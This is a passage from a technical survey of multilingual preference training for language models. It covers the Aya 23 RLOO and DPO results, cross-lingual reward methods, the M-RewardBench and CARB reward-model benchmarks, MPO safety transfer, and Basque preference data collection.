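The team built four sets of training data.

| Dataset | Languages | Prompts per language | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Five languages | English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 10,000 | 50,000 |
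| 23 languages, small | All | About 2,200 | 50,000 |
| 23 languages, large | All | 10,000 | 230,000 |

The first three are the same size, so they show the effect of spreading a fixed amount of data over more languages. The last shows the effect of more data in every language.

On each dataset, the team trained one policy with DPO and one with RLOO, the online method Nvidia later used with HelpSteer3. RLOO builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that adjusts the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE's updates are erratic, partly because some prompts earn high scores for almost any answer. RLOO corrects for this by measuring each of k answers to a prompt against the others:

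A_i = R_i − [ 1 / (k − 1) ] × Σ_{j≠i} R_j

R_i is the reward of answer i after the KL penalty, and A_i is its advantage. The policy then moves in the direction:

(1/k) × Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i|x)

RLOO is simpler than PPO because it gives a whole answer a single advantage instead of estimating one for every token. Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt, which reduces the update to:

½ (R_1 − R_2) × [ ∇ log π(y_1|x) − ∇ log π(y_2|x) ]

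If the two answers earn rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, their advantages are 0.8 and −0.8. The bracketed part has the same form as in the DPO gradient, so each update in effect compares the two answers. But here the policy has just written both answers, and the size of the update depends on the difference between their rewards.

RLOO uses the prompts and the reward model but not the stored pairs, so the contrast between translated and direct answers could influence only the DPO runs.

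Many of the runs took up to five days on eight H100 processors. A five-day run uses 960 hours of processor time, which costs about $2,900 at the rental price of $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

### How many languages are enough?

GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language. Because it could declare a tie, two equally good models would each win less than half the time, so a win rate means little without the loss rate. These are the averages over all 23 languages.

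| Training data | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| Five languages | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages, small | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 23 languages, large | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

Training only on English comparisons helped a little in the other 22 languages, where the RLOO model won 46.3% of the time and lost 39.3%, while the DPO model won 42.9% and lost 40.9%. Training on five languages helped much more in the remaining 18, but only with RLOO, which won 54.9% and lost 35.5%. DPO won 43.3% and lost 39.5%.

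The two RLOO averages imply a win rate of about 52.6% in the five training languages, slightly below the rate in the other 18, so languages with their own training prompts had no visible advantage.

Dang and colleagues conclude that multilingual preference data is necessary. Their RLOO results on open-ended requests support the narrower claim that data in several languages works much better than data in English alone, but that a model does not need data in every language it serves. DPO did benefit from wider coverage, as did RLOO on news summaries, which the team tested in 15 languages. RLOO's win rate on the summaries rose from 58.0% with English-only data to 65.1% with data in five languages and 70.7% with data in 23.

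English may benefit from training in other languages, but the results are mixed. Under RLOO, the English win rate was 47.5% when all 50,000 prompts were in English and 53.0% when only about 2,200 were. Under DPO, the same change lowered it from 52.0% to 44.5%. With 200 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about seven points in either direction, so neither change is well established. The averages over 23 languages are less affected by chance, although the same prompts recur in every language.

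More data helped DPO but not RLOO. On the largest dataset, the RLOO model got markedly worse after half a pass through the prompts, so the table shows results from an earlier checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect overoptimisation. A reward model may be easier to exploit in some languages than in others, and training in all 23 gives the policy more chances to do so.

RLOO also beat DPO in direct comparisons. With five training languages, it won 51.4% of the time and lost 38.8%. DPO came out ahead only in English after English-only training, where it won 46.5% to 37.5%. The overall result agrees with English-language evidence that well-tuned online training outperforms DPO on a fixed dataset.

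### Against other open models

The paper's headline result, a 54.4% win rate against the original Aya 23, comes from the five-language RLOO run. With ties excluded, that model's win rate was about 60%. The team compared the RLOO model trained on the largest dataset with other companies' models.

| Opponent | Original Aya 23 wins | RLOO model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 62.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.6% | 72.4% |
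| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 69.0% | 77.5% |

Aya 23 was well ahead of the models it was compared with even before preference training, because they were weak in many of the 23 languages. After preference training, it beat Mistral 97% of the time in Greek, but in English it lost to both Mistral (36.5% to 57.5%) and Llama 3 (37.5% to 59.0%).

The training did little damage to other abilities. Average accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test was 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On school mathematics problems in seven languages, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and 35.1% with RLOO. InstructGPT lost far more on some tests before OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its training.

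According to *Hearing to Translate* (2025), Cohere later combined the two approaches in Aya Expanse, a successor that covers 23 languages and went through offline and then online preference training.

### Whose preferences transferred?

Cohere's reward model, not speakers of the 23 languages, chose the preferred responses for DPO. It also supplied the rewards for RLOO, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The two models agreed on 87.3% of test pairs, so a policy trained to score well with one will usually score well with the other, whether or not speakers would agree. That figure may overstate their agreement on harder pairs, because the test compared answers from Command and Command R+, which differ considerably in multilingual ability.

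The team told the judge to look for an answer in the right language that met the request, made sense and was grammatical and fluent. These criteria leave out matters on which speakers may have strong views, such as how formally to address a stranger or which examples will be familiar. The test prompts left out such matters too, because they were translated from an English set whose creators had avoided cultural and geographic references. This makes scores easier to compare across languages, but it removes many of the questions on which people in different places would want different answers. The experiment therefore shows that fluency and general helpfulness transfer between languages, but it provides little evidence about tastes that vary between them.

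Dang and colleagues acknowledge that ShareGPT's prompts come disproportionately from Western users and that they ignored dialects. Their 23 languages are also relatively well served. They include none native to sub-Saharan Africa and omit Bengali and Urdu, which hundreds of millions of people speak. All 23 were part of Aya 23's pretraining and SFT, so an "unseen" language was absent only from the preference training.

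Transfer may be weaker for languages with less text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models on reasoning tasks in one language and tested them in others. Training in French raised scores on French tasks by 25.6 percentage points, and training only in Spanish came within one point of that gain. For Swahili and Telugu, training in the language itself had a larger advantage over training in another language. English was often not the best language to train in, and for two of the models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. These tasks have checkable answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about how preference training transfers.

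### A model's English as the teacher

Dang and colleagues needed a strong multilingual model to generate good answers and a reward model to identify them. Several later methods rely instead on a model's own ability in English.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles of the two answers in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer the same prompt in English and in another language, such as German, then translate the English answer into German. They used the translation as the chosen answer and the original German answer as the rejected one. For English prompts, they chose the original English answer over one translated from another language.

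The reversal makes sense because Llama 3 was much weaker outside English. GPT-4 rated Llama 3's English answers 9.60 out of 10 on average, its German answers 4.69 and its Russian answers 2.21. The German and Russian scores were low partly because Llama 3 often replied in the wrong language. Translations of its English answers scored 8.96 in German and 7.75 in Russian. Command R+, by contrast, wrote other languages well enough for its direct answers to beat translations. Whether a translated answer should count as good or bad therefore depends on how well the model writes the language directly.

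The team used 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Russian, and ran two rounds of DPO with an added SFT term. The average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 22.2%. The English win rate rose from 24.9% to 34.1%, and Chinese also improved, although it was not in the training data. Most of the average gain came in the first round, because the signal weakens as the gap between English and the other languages narrows. The method relies on the English answer being better, and it trains the model to write translated text.

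In a second paper, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided translating answers. They used the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on English data to score answers in Spanish, French, German and Russian. They scored each answer against the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the target language, and applied a length penalty. For each of 3,000 prompts, they paired the best and worst of ten answers for the next round of training.

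With an English prompt and GPT-4o as the reference, the scores picked the better answer in 61–69% of pairs for the four languages. This fell to 54–57% when the prompt was in the answer's own language, and was no better than chance when the team translated the answers into English first. Each figure is based on only 100 pairs per language.

Two rounds of preference training raised the average win rate by 12.7 points, but by only 6.0 after correction for length, so more than half of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. The model learned what counts as a good answer from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged answers to English prompts. The method transfers those judgements to Spanish and Russian with no test of whether speakers of those languages share them.

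### Agreement with an English answer

A model's English answers can also be wrong, so *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) selects a reliable one before using it as a guide. The model generates 30 English answers to a prompt, and the method keeps the one most consistent with the rest. The model also generates 30 answers in each of the other languages. In each language, the answer closest to the English reference becomes the chosen one and the furthest becomes the rejected one.

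The method measures closeness differently depending on the task. It compares final numbers for mathematics and code for programming. For general requests, it uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The team trained three small models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, and also tested them in other languages. On mathematics questions, which have known answers, the English reference chosen for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model was correct 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% for an English answer picked at random. The model's accuracy in ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1%, close to the 65.8% it reached when the team used the true answers to choose the reference.

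On general requests, Llama 3 8B's average length-corrected win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 44.1% to 55.3%. The language-imbalance method instead lowered it to 42.7%. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, that method lowered the average from 33.6% to 20.5% while improving results in English, which suggests that it fails when a model translates badly. However, Zhang and colleagues ran only one round of training, and Yang and colleagues designed their method for several.

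CM-Align could not compensate for a model's very weak initial ability in a language. It raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on Swahili mathematics from 3.2% to only 8.0%.

An arithmetic problem should have the same answer in every language, but the most common English advice on a wedding gift or a letter of condolence may be wrong for a reader of another language. CM-Align would still label the answer most like the English one as chosen, and could reject one that followed local custom. Its consistency filter removes answers that are unusual in English, so it would keep common advice that suits only English speakers.

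### Ranking answers within each language

*CroCo* keeps an outside reward model but does not use it to compare answers across languages. The policy generates 64 answers to a translated prompt, and the reward model, trained on English preferences, scores them. The chosen answer is the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer is the one whose score is nearest to two standard deviations below the average. This gives a clear contrast without always using the worst answer.

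This works even if the reward model scores answers too low in some languages. If it scores every Danish answer two points too low, their order stays the same, so the DPO pairs don't change. The reward model still has to work in Danish, and the one used here was built on a multilingual language model.

The team trained two models, with 9 billion and 3 billion parameters, in English and six other European languages. After correction for length, one judge preferred the larger model to its original version in 53.8–58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 55.5–66.3%. Gains were smaller with a second judge, which slightly preferred the smaller model's original version in Danish and English. Scores on standard tests changed little, whereas SFT on translated answers lowered them by up to 11.3 points.

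Unlike Dang and colleagues, the CroCo team found no benefit from online over offline training. The two results need not conflict, because CroCo's offline pairs consist of the policy's own answers, while Dang and colleagues gave DPO answers from other models. Training on the policy's own answers may account for part of RLOO's advantage.

CroCo takes a lot of compute because it generates 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, which comes to 1.28 million answers per language and about 9 million for all seven. It also relies on a reward model trained on English preferences to rank Danish answers as Danes would.

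### Putting English and local answers in one ranking

When a model often replies in English to prompts in other languages, the choice of language can itself become part of the comparison. Cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, gives the model four answers to each prompt. For a Korean prompt, the order is:

good Korean > good English > poor Korean > poor English

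Four ranked answers form six pairs. CRPO applies the DPO loss to each pair, with a weight that depends on how far apart the two answers are in the intended ranking and in the model's current ranking. An SFT term also trains the model to imitate the good Korean answer.

The data consisted of 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which GPT-5 translated into each language. The table shows length-corrected win rates for Llama 3 8B against its SFT version.

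| Language | DPO on English and local pairs | CRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% |

In Swahili and Bengali, ordinary DPO made the model worse than SFT alone, while CRPO made it better. Even with CRPO, the older Llama 2 7B did not improve on SFT, winning only 44.1% of comparisons in Swahili and 37.5% in Bengali. GPT-5 both translated text and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own translations.

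The order assumes that the answer preferred in UltraFeedback's English labels is still the better one in translation. It also places a good English answer above a poor Korean one. That may suit someone who reads both languages, but someone who reads only Korean would probably prefer the Korean answer. Nvidia's guidelines for HelpSteer3 similarly assumed that users are fluent in English.

### Starting with 100 comparisons

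Some methods still require data in the target language but are designed to work with a small amount. KTO, for example, does not need preference pairs. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a project on Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, for which such pairs are hard to collect. In that project, SFT combined with KTO reduced toxicity by 99%.

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use data from other languages to find a starting point from which a model can learn quickly. If L(θ; τ) is the DPO loss of a policy with parameters θ in language τ, ordinary multilingual training minimises the average of L over the training languages. Meta-learning minimises the average of:

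L( θ − α ∇L(θ; τ); τ )

The bracketed expression is the policy after one trial step of size α on comparisons in language τ. The program measures the loss after that step on fresh comparisons in the same language, then adjusts the starting point to lower that loss. The aim is a policy that improves quickly from a few examples of a new language, even if it is not the best policy in any language before that step. Lin and colleagues also apply the idea to reward models.

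With 100 comparisons in the target language, the method raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The advantage was clearest for a very small model with 270 million parameters. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, results on European languages were comparable to or better than the baselines.

For BLOOM, the benefit of meta-learning disappeared as local data grew. With 8,000 French comparisons, meta-learning had a win rate of 65.2%, against 56.9% for a policy first trained on all the source languages in the ordinary way. With 40,000, the ordinary method led by 73.7% to 71.4%, and it also led in Catalan and Romanian.

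The source languages did not have to resemble the target language. Starting points learned from Romance languages worked no better for French than those learned from Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi.

At $1.30 per judgement and three judgements per pair, 100 human comparisons would cost $390, so this approach could let many teams afford to include speakers' own preferences. Lin and colleagues did not test that. One of their two datasets was Okapi, in which ChatGPT had ranked answers after translation into English, and the judges were reward models trained on the same preference data as the policies. It is also unclear whether 100 pairs could teach a model where speakers' preferences differ from those in its source languages, because the few pairs on any one subject would have to outweigh thousands from elsewhere.

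## M-RewardBench and CARB: testing reward models across languages and cultures

Developers who train a model in many languages without hiring speakers of each one usually rely on a reward model to choose between answers. Most reward models were trained mainly on English comparisons. If a reward model misjudges answers in Greek or Hindi, training passes those errors on to the policy.

A reward-model benchmark tests a reward model on prompts whose better and worse answers are already known. The reward model scores each answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the better answer gets the highest score. With two answers per prompt, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

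### Translating an English test

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English benchmark with 2,985 prompts, into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese as two. People then checked the translations and removed items that make sense only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon".

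That left 2,869 items per language: 296 ordinary chat prompts, 407 harder ones, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning. The reasoning items, about half of the total, cover mathematics and programming, where the right answer rarely depends on who is asking. A separate part uses human ratings of translations between English and either German or Chinese.

Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample and at first agreed with the labels 80–87% of the time. Most disagreements were on safety items where the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels, and agreement then rose to 94–98%. This made the test more consistent, but it may also have removed cases where speakers disagreed with the English dataset about when a model should refuse.

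### The gap between English and other languages

Every model did worse on the translated test than on the English one. Gureja and colleagues compared language models prompted to pick the better answer, ordinary reward models that output a score, and DPO-trained policies judged by their implicit rewards. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for the prompted models and more than 8% for the other two kinds. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

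| Judge | Spanish | Indonesian | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 84.7% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 77.6% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 79.8% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B, reward model | 75.4% | 72.2% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, reward model | 74.8% | 66.8% | 56.3% | 57.2% | 57.7% |

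The Tülu reward model ordered three quarters of the Spanish pairs correctly but did little better than guessing in Hindi. Size does not explain the difference between the two kinds of judge, since Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied by less than four points across all the languages, while the similarly sized URM model's varied by almost 16.

The type of task also mattered. Among the ten best judges, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning. An English-trained judge is therefore safer to use for a mathematics problem than for a conversation.

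Average accuracy across all the judges was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), and tended to be higher in languages with more digital text. The benchmark has no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, so it probably understates how much accuracy drops in languages with very little text.

Some of the gap comes from how the test was translated. Accuracy was 1–3% lower when the team used NLLB, the system that translated Aya 23's training prompts, than when they used Google Translate. A clumsy translation may lose the detail that separates the two answers, even if the reward model interprets the translated text correctly.

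### Newer judges

Recent models have narrowed the gap. *CroCo*'s English-trained reward model, built on the multilingual Qwen3 8B, averaged 88.2% across the 23 languages, above GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5%. It scored 90–91% in six western European languages, which implies an average of about 87% in the other 17. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of CroCo's two judges, scored 90.8% overall.

So a strong multilingual base model seems to make up for much of the missing preference data, at least in these languages. *mR3* (2025) attributes the remaining weakness to a shortage of reasoning data in low-resource languages. The gap also differs between model families. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge answers about images, GPT models did slightly better outside English on mathematics and on detecting invented content, while two open model families did worse on at least one of those tasks.

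### The same answer with a different score

A judge can have high accuracy and still score the same answer differently depending on its language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges the same M-RewardBench answers in English and the other languages and compared the scores. Prompted judges, using a scale from one to five, scored answers in some languages about half a point higher than the same answers in others. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Reward models showed a similar pattern, with English scoring lowest.

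One Skywork reward model was 93% accurate in English and 87% accurate in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every answer that scored above the same fixed threshold, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One item asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly ranked the answer that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

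If a reward model gives every Ukrainian answer the same bonus, this does no harm when training compares only Ukrainian answers. But a policy that can switch languages may get a higher reward by switching to Ukrainian. The bonus also affects rules with fixed thresholds. A rule like Llama 2's, which acted on low safety scores, would apply less often in languages the reward model favours.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages whose text was harder for a model to predict did receive higher scores. Within a single language, though, less predictable chat answers tended to score lower, so uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in translation may also contribute, since Google Translate did most of the translation, although the paper describes the texts as professional human translations. Adjusting the scores separately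 for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average.

### Questions about ten cultures

M-RewardBench counts an answer preferred in English as better in Korean too, so it cannot detect cases where Koreans would disagree. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB) to look for such cases. It has 8,576 prompts in ten languages, and each language represents one culture or a group of cultures. Arabic, for example, covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

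| Domain | Prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 2,080 | The Cultural Atlas website and a database of cultural facts |
| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey |
| Idioms | 2,000 | Language-learning websites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of toxic text in several languages |

Each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A strong language model wrote the good answer from reference material about the right culture. Other models wrote the bad answers from material on the same topic but about the wrong culture, such as American or Mexican sources for a question about China.

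In one Chinese item, the question is which beliefs about people in China are true and culturally appropriate, given that some are wrong. The good answer is that Chinese people value collectivism, group harmony and family ties, and that they often face challenges with a strong sense of cooperation and responsibility. This is the kind of generalisation found in guides for foreign visitors, and many Chinese readers might object to it.

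The checks do not settle whether they would. Three students reviewed 200 items per culture. They read the source material to learn about each culture and used back-translation for languages they did not know. They agreed 72.5% of the time on whether the good answers were appropriate and 81.1% on whether the bad ones were wrong. CARB therefore tests a judge's knowledge of a culture as reference works describe it, which is only indirect evidence of what its members prefer. The values questions also allow only one correct answer, which leaves out disagreement within a country, the subject of the Community Alignment case.

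### How the judges scored

Prompted language models took most of the top places. The table compares the two best with two ordinary reward models.

| Judge | English | German | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 71.5% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 71.5% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.9% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
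| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

Values were the hardest domain, and they make up 39% of the English, Spanish and Arabic items but only 24% of the items in the other languages. Qwen3's scores therefore don't show that it understands German culture better than American or British culture. Comparisons between judges within one language are safer. The two reward models beat the prompted models in English but fell behind them in Chinese and Vietnamese. All the leading judges did well on safety.

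### Cultural knowledge or surface cues?

A judge could pick the right answer because it mentions China or is written in Chinese. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 everyday-knowledge items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the good answers in four ways. In the item about China, they:

- replaced collectivism with individualism
- removed the words "China" and "Chinese"
- translated the answer into Spanish
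- rephrased it without changing its meaning.

Only swapping the idea makes the answer wrong, so a good reward model's score should change a lot for that swap and little for the other changes. The best of the five reward models behaved this way. The weaker models' scores changed more when the label, language or wording changed than when the idea was swapped. A policy trained against one of them could raise its reward by naming the user's country more often.

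The reward model CroCo used performed best in this test, which supports that project's choice of judge. But none of the five reward models scored the same answer consistently across languages, and two favoured English. Prompted judges were split in the same way, but that evidence is weaker because the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text instead of prompting it for a verdict.

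### Which benchmark predicts a better policy?

Gureja and colleagues left open whether a high M-RewardBench score leads to a better multilingual policy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 reward models, using GRPO, and had GPT-4o rate the results on questions about local culture. CARB accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those ratings, and M-RewardBench accuracy for less than 10%.

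In two of the runs, the benchmarks ranked the reward models in opposite order. A Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 88.5% on M-RewardBench but 56.7% on CARB, and the policy trained with it scored 4.07 out of 10 on one cultural test. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored lower on M-RewardBench (83.8%) but higher on CARB (67.4%), and its policy scored 7.97 on the cultural test. The larger model may have produced a better policy for other reasons, so the correlation does not prove that cultural knowledge caused the higher score. Still, a developer who wants culturally suitable answers should not choose a reward model by its M-RewardBench score alone.

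### What local labels add

Zhang and colleagues also trained judges on cultural data, combining HelpSteer3, examples they prepared themselves, and CARE, a 2025 dataset of preferences between answers to culture-specific questions. In their method, Think-as-Locals, the judge writes criteria suited to the culture before choosing an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for choosing correctly and for writing criteria that make the correct choice more likely.

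These are accuracies on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, original training | 77.8% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on the cultural mixture | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 92.3% | 76.0% |

RM-R1 is another judge that reasons before choosing. Retraining it on the cultural mixture raised its CARB score by 20.9 points and its M-RewardBench score by only 1.4. The new method added another 3.3 points on CARB, so most of the improvement came from the data. A 7-billion-parameter judge could then beat one more than 30 times its size on cultural questions, but it remained far behind on general ones.

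The team's own examples may resemble its benchmark, which could inflate the gain. The comparison also combines all three datasets, so it does not show how much CARE contributed by itself.

Safety training also needs local labels, because some harms are specific to a place. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, separates these from harms that people recognise everywhere, and trains on both. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous in any country, but a nickname for an ethnic group may be a grave insult in one country and mean nothing in another. A translated English dataset is unlikely to contain that nickname, so somebody who lives where the nickname is an insult has to write the prompt and say which answer is acceptable.

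### Carrying English safety into other languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, take the opposite approach. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), treats a model's behaviour in English as the standard and trains it to behave the same way elsewhere. For a harmful request x with a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u, the reward gap is:

RG = (1/|y_s|) log π(y_s|x) − (1/|y_u|) log π(y_u|x)

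The vertical bars give an answer's length in tokens, so the gap compares average log-probabilities per token. Zhao and colleagues measured this gap on 100 translated pairs, along with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
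| Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attack success rate | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that the model assigns each token of the safe answer, on average, almost five times (e^1.58) the probability of each token of the unsafe one. In Bengali the ratio is only 1.04, so the model hardly distinguishes between the two answers.

MPO minimises the average of:

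( β RG_target − RG_English )² + ‖ h − h_ref ‖²

The first term pulls the gap in the target language towards a fixed English value from the original model. If β is 1, training in Bengali widens the gap between the two answers only until it reaches 1.58, whereas DPO can keep widening it. The second term keeps h, the model's internal representation of English prompts, close to the original, h_ref, to preserve the model's English ability.

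The team trained on 100 English safety pairs and their translations into six languages, 700 pairs in all. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
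| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO hardly helped in Swahili, where the translated pairs were probably worst. MPO did much better with the same pairs because the size of its target comes from English. Scores on general tests changed little, and average mathematics accuracy across the six languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

The attack success rate is a rough measure of safety. It counts an irrelevant answer as a successful attack, so some of the improvement in Swahili may come from clearer refusals rather than fewer harmful answers. A model that refused too many harmless requests would also score well.

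### Choosing between the two approaches

MPO should work best when English speakers and speakers of the target language would judge a response the same way, the model already behaves well in English, and a dangerous request is still dangerous after translation. Requests for weapons or help with fraud mostly meet these conditions. MPO is also far cheaper than hiring annotators in six languages, because only 100 source pairs need translating.

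A model cannot learn about a harm from English preference data that doesn't cover it, and it picks up English refusals along with English caution. For insults, etiquette, religious customs and political sensitivities, a developer needs judgements from people who know the local culture. A team with a small budget could use English data for the shared harms and spend its annotation money on local ones.

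The safety items that Gureja and colleagues relabelled are harder to classify. Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish speakers had sometimes preferred a helpful answer where MPO would train a model to refuse. Depending on the request, that training could correct a mistake or override a local preference, and translated English labels don't show which.

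## Basque: collecting preferences in a language with few resources

Basque, a language with no known relatives, ranks about 50th among the languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains roughly 1,000 times more English than Basque. In 2024, Basque had no preference dataset. In response, one project translated English comparisons, and another asked Basque speakers to make their own.

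### Translated comparisons

*Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi, 2024) describes building a Basque chatbot, Llama-eus, from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers continued pretraining the model on about 521 million words of Basque, mostly news and government documents, and mixed in some English to keep it from losing existing abilities. This raised its average score on 12 Basque tests from 48.8 to 61.2. Adding a larger and noisier collection more than doubled the Basque text in training but raised the average only to 61.8.

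For SFT, the team translated about 518,000 English examples into Basque with a machine-translation service. They translated UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, in the same way and ran DPO on the resulting 61,135 pairs. Training took 836 processor-hours, or about $2,500 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier.

Translation into Basque introduced errors into one published preference pair. The English prompt asks which emotion the sentence "I had a lovely day" conveys. The chosen answer is "happy", because "lovely" suggests a pleasant experience, and the rejected answer is "neutral". The Basque prompt uses *otoitz*, which means "prayer", for "sentence", perhaps because the Spanish word *oración* means both. The chosen answer then explains the word *xarmangarri*, which doesn't appear in the translated sentence. Although the Basque is poor, the preference label is still correct because "happy"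 remains the better answer.

To test the models, one native speaker judged their answers to 100 prompts that the team had translated by hand.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after Basque DPO | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base after Basque SFT only | 14% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama-eus after SFT | 23% | 41% | 36% |
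| Llama-eus after SFT and DPO | 30% | 37% | 33% |

DPO helped the model that had been trained on a lot of Basque text and slightly hurt the one that had not. These differences of four or seven answers in 100 could be due to chance, and the two models also differed in their earlier SFT. The benefit of training on Basque text is better established, because it also appears in the 12 tests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 91 of the same 100 prompts correctly in English, far more than even the best model did in Basque.

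### Two weeks of volunteers

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) at the University of the Basque Country asked the public to judge their own chatbot, Latxa, alongside other models. They collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 people in 14 days, just under eight per person. They used the preferences to rank 21 models and did not train any model on them.

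Any Basque speaker aged 14 or over could take part, whatever their level. Participants first reported their education and their level of Basque. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and a high or native level of Basque, so learners and people with less schooling had little influence on the ranking.

Each participant wrote a prompt, read answers from two models, and chose which answer had the better content and which had the better Basque. Ties were allowed. Participants who preferred one answer for its content and the other for its Basque also chose which was better overall. Projects in English rarely need a separate question about language, because their models nearly always write fluently. The organisers instructed every model to reply in formal, standard Basque, so the preferences contain little information about dialects or casual speech.

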